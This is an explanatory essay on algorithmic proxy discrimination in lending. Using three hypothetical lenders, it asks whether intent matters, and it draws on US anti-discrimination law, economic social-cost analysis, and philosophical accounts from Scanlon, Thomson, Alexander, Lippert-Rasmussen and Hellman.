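# Intent versus effect in assessing the social costs of proxy discrimination by algorithms

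## Proxies, intent, effect and social cost

Proxy discrimination is disadvantage to a protected group through a stand-in for the trait that defines the group. The law restricts unequal treatment based on certain traits, such as race, sex and marital status, which lawyers call protected traits. Lenders, employers and universities use decision rules, which are fixed methods, human or computed, for turning facts about people into decisions about them. A rule that mentions no protected trait is facially neutral, but it can still produce worse results for a protected group because other facts about a person carry information about the trait. In a segregated American city, for example, a ZIP code (the US postcode) is a good guide to a resident's race.

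Proxy discrimination is older than computers, but machine learning has made it much harder to avoid. If a lender removes race from the data, the training procedure will usually pick up other variables that lead to much the same decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this the proxy problem.

People who agree that proxy discrimination is a problem disagree about whether intent matters. A loan officer who uses ZIP codes to keep Black applicants out and a programmer who never noticed that using ZIP codes had this effect may leave exactly the same people without loans. Philosophers, judges and economists reach different conclusions about intent, partly because they are answering different questions.

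### One lender, told three ways

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits American lenders from discriminating against applicants on the basis of marital status. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan (2025) imagines a bank whose own model predicts more defaults among divorced borrowers. Because the bank may not refuse people for being divorced, it instead uses whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they hold. Each of these variables explains half of the variation in default risk. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all of the variation and the other two variables explain none. The name change predicted default only because it revealed a divorce, so it is redundant once the model includes marital status.

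Fagan calls this a toy example, and real proxies are less exact, since people change their names for many reasons. Invented figures illustrate his point more simply. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 200 of them are divorced. One in five of the divorced applicants would default, compared with one in twenty of the others. The bank uses names and accounts to decide, and refuses 100 people, 80 of them divorced. The two variables carry no information about repayment beyond marital status, so those 80 are no more likely to default than the 120 divorced applicants who got loans. Sixteen of the 80 would have defaulted and 64 would have repaid. Of the 20 refused applicants who are not divorced, 19 would have repaid. The bank has therefore turned away 83 people who would have repaid.

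Now hold those 100 refusals fixed, name by name, and change the story behind them.

The hostile lender wants no divorced customers. Its head of credit, who knows the law, looks for variables that identify divorced people without mentioning divorce, and finds these two.

The knowing lender built its model to predict default, not to exclude anyone. An analyst pointed out what the name-change variable actually measured, but the managers kept both variables because the model made money.

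The unaware lender fed several hundred variables into its training software. The software kept the two that reduced prediction error, and nobody at the bank asked why they worked.

Only the hostile lender has discriminatory intent as American courts understand it, which means adopting a rule because of its effect on a group. In a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that the decision maker must act "because of" the adverse effect, not merely "in spite of" it. The knowing lender foresees the refusals as clearly as the hostile lender does, but it acts in spite of them and doesn't care which group they fall on. If divorced borrowers began repaying as reliably as everyone else, the knowing lender would drop the name-change variable, while the hostile lender would keep it.

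The distinction between a lender that knows and one that doesn't is less stable, because an unaware bank becomes a knowing one as soon as someone shows it the statistician's result. Fagan also notes that the law assumes a stronger link between a variable and a protected trait is easier to see, so a decision maker who relies on a very strong link has trouble pleading ignorance. A bank that had every reason to check but chose not to falls somewhere in between, and the law has never settled how to treat it.

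### What makes a variable a proxy

In the simplest sense, a proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected trait and can stand in for it in a decision rule. The name change is a proxy at all three banks by that definition. Many writers add further conditions, sometimes including intent.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) separates three elements in the competing definitions: a variable's capacity to reveal a trait, the actual use of that variable in a decision, and what Tschantz calls bottom-line impact, meaning that the decisions end up associated with the trait. Tschantz thinks capacity alone is too weak a test. A doctor might use a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele to predict sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, because it bears directly on the disease. A narrower definition,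 which Tschantz takes from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, requires that the decision rule use the variable because of its link to the protected trait. The sickle cell test fails this condition, but the lender's name change meets it, even at the bank where nobody noticed, since "because" here refers to how the statistics work and not to what anyone had in mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides the field along different lines, and its four accounts give different verdicts on familiar cases:

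- On the statistical-fit account, a variable is a proxy if it correlates strongly enough with the trait. Nobody has settled how strongly, or whether the correlation must run both ways. Nearly everyone who attended a women's college is a woman, but most women did not attend one.
- On the information-value account, a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the trait. The name change qualifies. ZIP code, surprisingly, does not, because it also tracks wealth and income, which bear on repayment in their own right.
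- On the explanatory account, a variable is a proxy if past injustice against the group explains why the two go together. ZIP code now qualifies as a proxy for race, because of housing discrimination. The name change probably does not, since the link between divorce and surnames owes more to marriage customs than to the mistreatment of divorced people.
- On the intention account, a person makes a variable into a proxy by deliberately using it to select for or against people with the trait. The hostile lender is then using a proxy, and the unaware lender, with the same model and the same refusals, is not.

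The intention account captures something about how courts reason. As a starting definition, though, it settles the disputed question in advance, because unintended proxy discrimination cannot exist if nothing is a proxy until somebody means it to be one. The plain definition leaves the question open. Under the plain definition, all three banks use the same proxy, and one can then ask what difference their reasons for using it make.

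### Effect, treatment and impact

A discriminatory effect is the worse result that a rule produces for a protected group, whatever the reason for adopting it. In the invented figures, the bank refuses 40 percent of divorced applicants and 2.5 percent of the others, so its approval rates are 60 percent and 97.5 percent, a ratio of about 0.62. Under a rule of thumb that grew out of 1978 guidelines from US employment regulators, a ratio below four-fifths could oblige an employer to justify its method. Fagan reports that lawyers now widely regard the cut-off as arbitrary, but the bank would fall below it by the same wide margin in every version of the story.

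American law has two main ways of addressing such a case. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and the hostile lender is liable for it if a plaintiff can prove that its head of credit intended to discriminate. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. It requires no proof of intent, so it is the natural claim against the unaware lender.

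The knowing lender fits badly into either category. It has no discriminatory intent under the Supreme Court's formula. Fagan nevertheless argues that a decision maker in substance commits disparate treatment if it knowingly keeps a variable that is a perfect or nearly perfect substitute for a protected trait and does nothing except screen for that trait. He adds that liability in such cases should be strict, so that using the variable is enough, whatever the motive.

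In a disparate impact case, the applicants first show the disparity. The lender then answers that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and predicting default plainly is one. The applicants can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which is another rule that serves the same lawful goal with less disadvantage to the protected group. In Fagan's example, the statistician replaces the two offending variables with the applicant's history of military service, which is unrelated to marital status. If the new model predicts default just as well and leads to a loan for even one more divorced applicant, it is the better rule. Fagan concedes that this discovery is improbable, because a variable that predicted default so well in his example would probably correlate with marital status too. When the trait itself predicts the outcome, an equally accurate substitute that is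 entirely free of the trait may not exist, and the practical question becomes how much accuracy a lender should give up. Fagan mostly does not address that question, except where the loss of accuracy is small.

His lending example also assumes a legal standard that the federal government has since withdrawn. For almost fifty years Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, deleted that reference. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which takes effect 90 days after publication, provides that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. Some of the rule's supporters told the CFPB that the ban on disparate treatment still protects borrowers adequately, including against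 a creditor who uses a proxy on purpose.

So the hostile lender can still be liable under the regulation and the unaware lender cannot, although they refused the same 100 people. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal court to undo the change. Rouzer (2026) reports the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

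### Social cost

Economists who study law would start instead from social cost, the total loss that a rule imposes on everyone affected, including the cost of finding and enforcing a better one. Fagan breaks the welfare effects of a discriminatory practice into the private goals of the lender, the social cost of the discrimination itself, and the private cost of developing alternatives. He thinks American anti-discrimination law already works roughly this way, in that the first question is whether a goal is acceptable and the second is how to reach it at the lowest cost.

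Suppose that each of the 83 people the bank refused who would have repaid borrows elsewhere for $500 more. Their combined loss is $41,500. Suppose also that another model would cut their number to 63 without changing the bank's profits. Switching would save $10,000, so it is worth doing if finding the model and getting the bank to use it costs less than that. A lawmaker who believes that a refusal does more harm to members of a group that other lenders also turn away can assign a higher value to those losses. The calculation does not include the bank's reasons for choosing its variables.

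### Three questions

People arguing about intent often conflate whether the lender acted wrongly, whether the law should forbid what it did, and how much harm it caused.

A person's moral judgment of a lender can differ from their view of what the law should prohibit. Someone may think the hostile lender far worse than the unaware one and still want a law that looks only at results, because motives are hard to prove. Fagan points out that intentional discrimination tends to be hidden, on a private email server or inside an employer's head, whereas anyone with the data can find a disparity across a whole population of applicants. Tort law already imposes strict liability in some areas for reasons that have little to do with blame. A lawmaker may also judge the knowing lender's conduct wrong but leave it lawful because policing it would cost more than it saved.

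The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, disputed the familiar moral view that an actor's intentions determine whether an act wrongfully discriminates.

Fagan argues, most directly in a footnote, that the social cost of proxy discrimination is the same whether a policy produces its discriminatory effect on purpose or by accident. In his view, so long as the goal is acceptable, lawmakers simply minimise the cost of reaching it. In the same note, he refers readers interested in discriminatory intent to Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024), where she argues that intentions matter in American constitutional law, but only the intention to harm. The two positions are compatible because a constitution might forbid acting from a wish to harm people even when the total harm is no greater than an honest mistake would have caused.

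In the main text, Fagan moves from a claim about harm to one about law, writing that, from a social welfare perspective, lawmakers "ignore intent". This follows from the footnote only if the law's sole purpose is to reduce harm and a refusal does the same harm whatever the motive. His condition about acceptable goals also makes some intent relevant. Predicting default is an acceptable goal but keeping divorced people out is not, and his framework prohibits discrimination with an unlawful goal outright, without weighing costs. A court would therefore weigh the costs of the hostile lender's policy only if it took the lender's goal to be the one in its business plan rather than the one its head of credit had in mind.

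## Moral arguments from paired cases with the same outcome

Philosophers often test whether intention matters morally by comparing two cases that have the same outcome and differ only in what the agent meant to do. The three lenders are cases of this kind. If refusing those 100 people out of dislike for the divorced seems worse than refusing them to avoid bad debts, then intention appears to matter.

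The method's weak point is that it relies entirely on intuition. Someone who recoils from the hostile lender may be reacting to the policy, or only to the head of credit. They may also be influenced by knowing that people with such motives usually do more harm than the case describes. Much of the dispute is about which of these explains the intuition.

### Two bombers

The best-known pair comes from the ethics of war. A strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill civilians who live nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to break public support for the war, and this raid is just as likely to shorten the war. Many people think the attack on the factory can be permissible but the terror raid cannot.

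The principle of double effect would explain that difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. The entry credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend to save their own lives and not to kill. The principle doesn't excuse every foreseen harm. In the rules of war that T. M. Scanlon assumes in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000), the attacker must also take care to limit civilian deaths, and the expected deaths must be proportionate to the military objective.

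Scanlon gives a hospital version in which the outcomes match even more closely. Six patients have the same fatal disease, and there is only enough medicine to save either one of them, who needs all of it, or the other five. Giving it to the five is permissible. Now suppose the five need organ transplants instead, and the doctors withhold the medicine from the sixth so that he dies in time to supply the organs. In both cases the doctors withhold the same drug, one patient dies and five live, but everyone with whom Scanlon had discussed the second case rejected it, and the doctors' intention seems to explain why.

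It explains other cases badly. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people onto one where it will kill one. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added a loop to the side track, so that the trolley would circle back and kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it. Hitting that person now looks like a means of saving the five, but diverting the trolley still seems permissible.

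The principle is also awkward to apply to lending. The hostile lender is an easy case because it wants to exclude divorced people as an end in itself, whereas even the terror bomber would be content for the civilians to live if the war ended anyway. American courts would in effect treat the knowing lender like the strategic bomber, because it acts in spite of the disparity. But the strategic bomber's raid on the factory would work just as well if the neighbourhood were empty, while the name-change variable would be useless to the bank if no divorced people applied. In that respect the knowing lender resembles the terror bomber, who uses the harm as a means and would stop if it stopped working.

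The bank can reply that the loss to divorced applicants who would have repaid is a side effect, since it would gladly lend to them if it could tell them from the others. The verdict therefore depends on whether we describe the bank as refusing bad risks or as refusing divorced people. The strategic bomber's true counterpart is a lender that uses a variable such as income, which predicts default in its own right and happens to disadvantage divorced people more than others. The unaware lender neither intended nor foresaw the disparity, so any complaint against it has to be about carelessness.

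A bank that passes the test of intention must also pass the test of proportion. This bank avoided 17 defaults by turning away 83 people who would have repaid. Whether that is proportionate depends on how much a default costs the bank and how much a refusal harms a borrower, neither of which can be determined from the bank's motives. Fagan also uses the bomber cases, to argue that lawmakers should look only at outcomes.

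### Judgments of lesser worth

In *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal theorist Larry Alexander (1992) accepted that most wrongful discrimination is wrong because of its consequences. He made an exception for treating people worse because of a mistaken judgment that they have less moral worth, as in Nazi bias against Jews. He considered such treatment wrong however small its effects, because it is "a failure to show the moral respect due the recipient".

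Alexander later abandoned this view, as Thomsen (2023) points out in *No Disrespect*, but other philosophers have developed it. In Benjamin Eidelson's version, which Thomsen considers the most sophisticated, a person can be disrespectful by failing to give someone's interests the weight they deserve, even without believing that anyone is inferior.

On Alexander's account, whether the hostile lender acts wrongly depends on why the head of credit is hostile, which the story doesn't specify. If the head of credit thinks divorced people matter less than others, the policy is wrong even if it harms nobody. If the head of credit merely dislikes dealing with them, the policy involves no false judgment of their worth. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination* (2006), calls this brute discrimination and compares it to a liking for good-looking people. The knowing and unaware lenders act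 wrongly on Alexander's account only because of their results, but on Eidelson's account either could be wrong for showing disrespect. The knowing lender is disrespectful if it would have dropped a variable that had the same effect on customers it cared about more. The unaware lender could be disrespectful too, since Thomsen observes that a person can discount other people's interests through negligence.

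The philosopher Richard Arneson draws the boundary elsewhere in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (2006), arguing that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when someone treats a person differently because of unwarranted animus or prejudice against people of that type. Animus includes plain aversion, so the hostile lender acts wrongly whatever its head of credit thinks about anyone's worth. Prejudice is a belief formed in a culpably careless or biased way, even if the belief is true, and higher stakes require more care. Relying on sound statistics about a group is not prejudice. On this account the knowing lender does nothing intrinsically wrong, because its belief about divorced borrowers is accurate and well founded. The unaware lender does nothing intrinsically wrong either, because it has no belief about divorced borrowers.

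Arneson also concludes that disparate impact does not matter morally in itself, although bad enough consequences can make an otherwise innocent act wrong. He was working out what a believer in moral rights and constraints should say about discrimination, and he notes that he would not ultimately endorse that moral framework.

Lippert-Rasmussen used paired cases to attack Alexander's account. In one, retold by Thomsen, two scientists perform the same painful experiments on animals for a small human benefit. Suppose that animals have the same moral status as people. One scientist has good grounds for believing that animals count for less but is mistaken. The other correctly believes that they count equally and experiments on them anyway. Only the first acts on a false judgment of worth, yet if either behaves worse, it seems to be the second. So a false judgment of worth can hardly be what makes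 the experiments wrong.

Eidelson replied that both scientists fail to give the animals' interests proper weight, and that the second does so with contempt, an especially bad form of disrespect. So Lippert-Rasmussen built another pair to isolate contempt. Two scientists, Red and White, go along with a custom of experimenting on people, and both have good grounds for the false belief that Yorks count for less than Lancasters. Red experiments on Yorks. White experiments on Lancasters, whom she regards as the worthier group, so only White shows contempt. It isn't obvious that White acts any worse than Red.

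The same doubt affects the ranking of the lenders. One lender is hostile to divorced people and sincerely thinks they matter less. Another knows that they are its customers' equals and shuts them out because doing so is profitable. Many people would hesitate to call the second lender's conduct better. If they are right to hesitate, an act done from malice towards a group is not always worse than one done from indifference to it.

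### Judging the act and judging the agent

Thomson thought that the bomber cases and others like them lead people to confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person doing it is morally at fault. Her main example, in *Physician-Assisted Suicide* (Thomson, 1999), is a doctor treating a dying patient in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill the patient, who wants the drug. One doctor might give it meaning to end the pain by ending the patient's life. Another might mean only to relieve the pain, knowing that death will follow. Thomson found it absurd that the injection should be permissible from one doctor and impermissible from the other. In her view, the patient should not have to wait for a kinder doctor, so even one who hates the patient and relishes the death may give the drug, though that motive is a serious moral fault.

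She supported this with an argument about the patient's loved ones, who want the doctor to give the injection. If the doctor's motive made the injection impermissible, they would be wanting someone to do what morality forbids, and should be ashamed. Since they have nothing to be ashamed of, the injection must be permissible whatever the doctor intends.

Alec Walen rejects that last step. In *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, Walen (2004) argues that people can want an act done without endorsing the intention behind it. In his example, Ben is about to murder Ana, and Charlie, who knows nothing of this, is about to shoot Ben out of malice. Deborah sees everything and has time only to shout "Shoot!" She may shout it, although Charlie's act is morally on a par with attempted murder. Similarly, a depositor could want the hostile lender to continue using a model that keeps the bank solvent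 and still think the bank is wrong to use it. Walen adds that two intentions behind the same act are also two plans, and an unexpected result can fulfill one but not the other. If the patient survives the dose without pain, the doctor who wanted to relieve pain has succeeded and the doctor who wanted to kill has not.

Scanlon agreed with Thomson about the bombers but wanted a fuller explanation of the mistake. He imagined a commander asking the prime minister whether a planned raid would be permissible. The raid will destroy a factory, kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. It would be bizarre for the prime minister to reply that it depends on which of those results the commander would be aiming at. When we decide what to do, we should consider the facts that count for and against an act. We ask which facts moved someone only when we look back and criticise them.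 On his account, terror bombing is wrong because civilians are not a military target, so the raid lacks the only thing that could justify the killing. The bombers reason badly because they ignore this, and it is easy to mistake their bad reasoning for what makes the raid wrong.

The bank's board would ask Scanlon's question before the policy takes effect: may we use the name-change variable? The relevant facts are that the variable screens for divorce and that using it will turn away nearly five good borrowers for every default it prevents. The answer should be the same whichever lender is asking. If preventing defaults justifies the policy, it justifies the hostile lender's policy too, and that lender's head of credit is a bad person doing something permissible. If it doesn't, the knowing lender's lack of malice is no defence. The unaware lender cannot ask the question properly because it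 doesn't know that the variable screens for divorce, so its fault would lie in not finding out.

Arneson's reply to Thomson has more force for hiring and lending decisions than for medical ones. He distinguishes a thin description of an act, which leaves out motive, from a thick one, which includes it. Declining to share an ice cream with a little brother may be permissible under the thin description, while declining out of spite is wrong. Thomson's examples tend to be acts that there are very strong reasons to perform, such as relieving agony, and it is usually better to do those for a bad reason than not at all. Many other decisions are optional. Arneson suggests that an employer may be free to pass over the best-qualified applicant, but not out of misogyny. He doubts that anyone has a basic right to a job or a bank loan on merit, so on his view refusing a loan is much more like refusing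 to share ice cream than like giving an injection to relieve agony.

Thomsen tests this idea with another optional act. Adam is thinking of starting a study group and gives less weight to the benefit Fatima would get from it because she is Arab. He also enjoys the company of Arabs, so the two attitudes cancel out and he invites her along with everyone else. He discounts her interests just as disrespectfully as he would have if he had left her out. Yet there seems to be nothing wrong with the invitation, only with Adam. The same seems roughly true of a lender that despises divorced people but approves a particular applicant because the loan is too profitable to refuse.

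Scanlon accepted that intention sometimes matters. In one example, someone confides a campaign strategy to a close friend who is secretly planning to run for the same office. The friend acts wrongly by letting the conversation continue, because the speaker is confiding under a false belief. Loan applicants are in a similar position when they give a hostile lender their bank records, believing that it wants to know whether they will repay. But this wrong comes from the deception, so a lender that openly advertised its dislike of divorced people would not commit it.

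In a 2008 book, Scanlon went further and allowed that it may be permissible to deny someone a benefit but not permissible to do so because one regards that person's race as inferior. He explained this by the meaning of the act, which is objectionable when its victims can reasonably find it insulting. Hellman also bases the wrong of discrimination on what an act expresses, though her account differs from his. Lippert-Rasmussen challenged Scanlon, arguing that discrimination based on a ranking of groups is not necessarily more objectionable than other kinds. Red and White give some reason to agree with Lippert-Rasmussen. Scanlon's explanation also has trouble with secret motives. All three banks send the same refusal letter, so unless the head of credit's emails become public, the divorced applicants have the same grounds for taking offence in each case.

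### Discrimination that harms nobody

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. He ranks outcomes by a principle borrowed from Arneson, on which a gain in wellbeing is worth more the larger it is, the worse off the recipient otherwise is, and the more the recipient deserves it. Discrimination against groups that matter socially is especially harmful because stigma spreads from its victims to other members of the group, and because many small refusals add up to a serious loss of opportunity. He would therefore assess whole series of acts as well as single ones. On this account, discrimination that produces the best available outcome is not wrong, although we may still criticise the discriminator's reasoning and character. He cites Thomson and Scanlon in support of separating that criticism from the judgment of whether the act is wrong.

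On this account, the three banks act equally wrongly if they cause the same losses and the same stigma. But intention still matters because it affects what people deserve. Lippert-Rasmussen supposes that wrongful discriminators deserve less than other people, so a loss matters less when it falls on them than when it falls on their victims or on bystanders. On this view, the better of two remedies with the same total cost is the one that puts more of the cost on the hostile lender, although a dollar total that ignores desert would rank them equally.

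One case is a problem for the harm account, which holds that discrimination is wrong because it harms people. The head of a German university in the 1930s refuses to promote a Jewish employee, who then emigrates to the United States and ends up much better off. It seems absurd to say that the head did nothing wrong. Defenders of the account can answer that the good outcome was luck, that the refusal contributed to a wider persecution, or that the right comparison is with a world in which nobody discriminated against the employee.

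Slavny and Parr (2015) try to block all of these answers in *Harmless Discrimination*. In their example, Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, doesn't want to be around students with dark skin. She has read Lippert-Rasmussen and believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she uses her connections to get every applicant she rejects on these grounds an extra place at Oxford, without disadvantaging anyone else. The applicants are indifferent between the two universities, and Helen hides her discrimination well enough that it encourages nobody else. In a later variation, she rejects no one and only adds the Oxford offer. In the last, the applicants prefer Oxford, so her racism benefits them. Slavny and Parr think she still acts wrongly because of her motive.

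Someone who thinks that only outcomes count can either say that Helen does nothing wrong, however unpleasant she may be, or count the affront to the applicants' dignity as a harm, even though they never feel it or learn of it. Slavny and Parr object that the second response would turn almost every rival theory of discrimination into a theory about harm, so the harm account would no longer be distinctive.

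Suppose the hostile lender copies Helen and arranges for a competitor to give every divorced applicant it refuses the same loan on the same terms, with no delay, and nobody ever finds out why. The 64 who would have repaid no longer lose the $500 each that the earlier example assumed, so the social cost falls by $32,000. An economist must then either record the bank's dislike of divorced people as costing nothing or add a cost that no borrower bears. A knowing or unaware lender that made the same arrangement would do nothing wrong under the harm account, and little wrong under Alexander's.

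Thomsen doubts that the Helen case supports Slavny and Parr's conclusion. Helen's racism may simply be an aversion, unrelated to her view of anyone's worth. She also breaks the rules of her job and would cause offence if her secret got out. To separate these factors from disrespect, Thomsen imagines another Helen who has no prejudice and steers dark-skinned applicants to Oxford to win a drunken bet that she can subvert the admissions process without being discovered. Thomsen finds her conduct about as bad as the original Helen's.

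Slavny and Parr had tried to rule out professional duty with the example of a millionaire, with no employer to betray, who gives money to people picked at random from the phone book but skips those he dislikes on racist grounds. Thomsen answers that the people he skips lose a gift they would otherwise have received, so the example isn't harmless. Both replies weaken the evidence that contempt alone can make an act wrong, but the bet does so only for readers who share Thomsen's reaction to it. It is much easier to establish that Helen is at fault than that offering someone a place they prefer is wrong.

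### Why the pairs cannot measure social cost

However these disputes are resolved, paired cases are relevant to whether an act is wrong and who is to blame. They cannot show how large a social cost is, because the writer fixes the outcome in advance. The hostile and knowing lenders cause the same losses because the example stipulates it. Whether real lenders with hostile motives do more damage than careless ones is a factual question that a better-designed example would not help answer.

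The pairs can also support a judgment that one act is worse than another without showing how much worse it is. An economist persuaded by Alexander or by Slavny and Parr could add disrespect to a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by adding up people's wellbeing, but would need to know how much it weighs against money or housing. Slavny and Parr leave open that a large enough benefit to the applicants could defeat the wrongness of the discrimination, as when discrimination by an officer at a much lower-ranking university leads to their getting into Oxford, which would mean that the wrong has a finite weight.

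A large social cost can also arise without anyone acting wrongly. Arneson borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed that a city can become sharply segregated if each household moves to avoid being in a local minority, even if nobody minds living near people of another race. Arneson thinks such mild preferences are arguably innocent. He supposes that white families are richer and better educated, and that poor children gain a great deal from growing up near them. Segregation would then seriously harm Black children and barely benefit white ones. Arneson argues that preventing this harm could be reason enough for a law against racial discrimination in housing, even if the choices it forbids would not otherwise be immoral.

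## Hellman's accounts of wrongful discrimination

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has given three explanations of why treating some people worse than others can be wrong. In her 2008 book, *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, she argues that it can be wrong because of what it expresses about the people it disadvantages. In her later work on data and algorithms, she argues that it can be wrong because it makes an earlier injustice worse. In her 2024 article on university admissions, she argues that a government's wish to harm people is enough to make a law unconstitutional. Motive has no role of its own in the book, a small role in the work on data and a decisive role in the article on admissions, so a citation of Hellman on intent is ambiguous unless it specifies the work.

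### Treatment that demeans

Most rules that sort people wrong nobody. A minimum driving age of sixteen treats fifteen-year-olds worse than sixteen-year-olds, but they have no serious complaint. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans the people it disadvantages. By her definition, an act demeans someone if it expresses that the person deserves less concern and respect than others, and if whoever does it has some power over that person. A landlord who advertises that certain kinds of people need not apply can demean them because the landlord controls housing they need, whereas a tenant who calls a landlord worthless is rude but lacks that power.

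What an act expresses depends on convention and history. Refusing everyone whose surname begins with M would be foolish, but nobody has ever treated people with that initial as a lower class of human being, whereas people have long been treated that way because of their race or sex. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that the law protects some traits and not others because unequal treatment by race or sex is much more likely to denigrate people than unequal treatment by initial.

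Hellman thinks each act has a correct interpretation, roughly the one people would reach under ideal conditions for judging it, so neither the person acting nor the people affected decide what the act expresses, and a whole society can get it wrong. She leaves those ideal conditions vague, which is a problem because the disputed cases tend to be the ones in which well-informed people disagree about whether a practice is an insult.

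Hellman argues that a bad motive is neither necessary nor sufficient for wrongful discrimination, because a complaint of discrimination is about how someone has treated others, and a motive is a fact about the person who does the sorting. An employer can demean women while sincerely trying to protect them, and a spiteful person can act in ways that express nothing about the victim. For example, a head of credit who hates divorced people, and can think of no better plan, might adopt the ordinary lending rule of a higher minimum income for everybody. Hellman also argues that motive does not determine what kind of distinction someone has drawn. If an official reserves a post for men because men there and then usually have more business experience, the rule sorts people by sex, even though the official's purpose is to select for experience. People also sort others without realising it.

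A critic can object that an act may demean people without wronging them. Imagine a bank that lends to everyone on the same terms, but whose staff address married customers by title and divorced customers by first name. The staff mean nothing by it and no customer minds. If the habit is correctly interpreted as demeaning, Hellman has to say that the bank wrongs its divorced customers, and the critic can fairly ask how. The bank has taken nothing from them, broken no promise, offered them the same terms as everyone else and thought no ill of them. Hellman can answer that people have a claim to equal respect. The critic will reply that we can't know what this claim requires until we have worked out what rights people have and what is fair, and that by then the appeal to respect adds nothing.

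This objection is harder for Hellman to answer than it would be for Alexander, who could point to the decision maker's false judgment of a person's worth. Hellman's account doesn't rely on such a judgment, and it doesn't require a material loss either. The objection has less force in lending, where any insult usually comes with a refusal, and the question is whether the insult makes the refusal worse and by how much.

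All three lenders use the same variables and have the same power over applicants, so on Hellman's account the hostile lender's malice makes no difference unless it becomes part of what a refusal publicly means. Secret motives were a difficulty for Scanlon, but Hellman can accept that a refusal letter means the same thing from all three banks. That meaning may depend on the variable. Counting joint accounts looks like routine bookkeeping, but counting a name change against an applicant looks like a comment on women who have left their husbands, because most people who change their surname do so when they marry or divorce, and most of them are women.

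### Making an old injustice worse

Income requirements for loans demean hardly anyone, since banks everywhere use them and applicants expect them. But they can still fall hardest on people whose incomes are low because employers treated them unjustly, and Hellman developed a different account of wrongful discrimination for such cases.

Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, revived an idea from a 1969 federal appeals court decision. The court had stopped an employer from using a seniority system that in effect kept Black workers out of its better-paid jobs, reasoning that the system carried past discrimination into the present. Hellman built on this idea to defend a general duty to avoid compounding injustice, which she thinks explains why disparate impact sometimes wrongs its victims.

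Someone compounds an injustice if they worsen its harm and take the injustice, or its effects, as a reason for acting. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) retells an example of Hellman's in which a shopkeeper is struggling after a robbery when a rival opens a business down the street. The rival worsens the effects of the robbery, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the weakness it caused, was a reason for opening there. A state meets both conditions if it denies a prisoner early release because he was abused as a child and such abuse predicts reoffending.

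Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, applies the duty not to compound injustice to prediction from data. Her clearest case is a life insurer that charges a woman named Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. Because few decisions use a victim's status so directly, Hellman adds the case of Aliyah, whose badly funded school left her without the skills employers want. An employer who rejects Aliyah does so because she lacks those skills, not because of her school. Hellman accepts that the state bears more of the blame, but thinks the employer still bears some, since it chose its criteria knowing that the schools were unequal. Under her refined definition, relying on the immediate results of an injustice is enough to compound it.

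Hellman distinguishes a direct and an indirect case in lending. In the direct case, a lender uses sex itself to predict repayment, and sex predicts repayment because employers pay women less for comparable work. In the indirect case, the lender uses income, which is linked to sex by the same unequal pay. In an invented example of the indirect case, an employer might pay a man $60,000 and a woman $48,000 for identical jobs, only because of her sex. If a bank lends only to people who earn at least $50,000, the woman loses $12,000 a year to her employer's discrimination and is then refused a loan because of that shortfall.

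Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that is accurately recorded in data. When sexist managers give good female employees poor ratings, or when police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, the data are inaccurate and better data would help. But the underpaid woman really does earn $48,000, and nothing in the bank's file on her is false, so more careful measurement wouldn't help her. Neither would a rule of treating similar applicants similarly, because she and her colleague differ on the measure the bank cares about. Hellman expects the errors to shrink as data collection improves, which would make accurately recorded injustices a growing share of the problem.

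Her earlier article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* makes a related point about mistakes, in a passage that Eidelson quotes. If the data indicate that one group reoffends more than another, an algorithm will label more of that group's members high risk, both correctly and incorrectly, even if it is equally reliable for both groups.

Using different variables may not help much. In another of Hellman's examples, a Black man named Darnell has a lower salary because employers have discriminated against him. A lender that worries about relying on salary asks a machine-learning system for other predictors, and gets credit history, health and marital status. All three may result from the same discrimination, since a low salary damages a credit record, the stress of discrimination damages health, and men who earn little are less likely to marry. Hellman concludes that the lender has to instruct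 the system explicitly to look for predictors that reduce the disparity. If that makes the predictions much less accurate, she takes the loss as a sign of how much they depend on past injustice.

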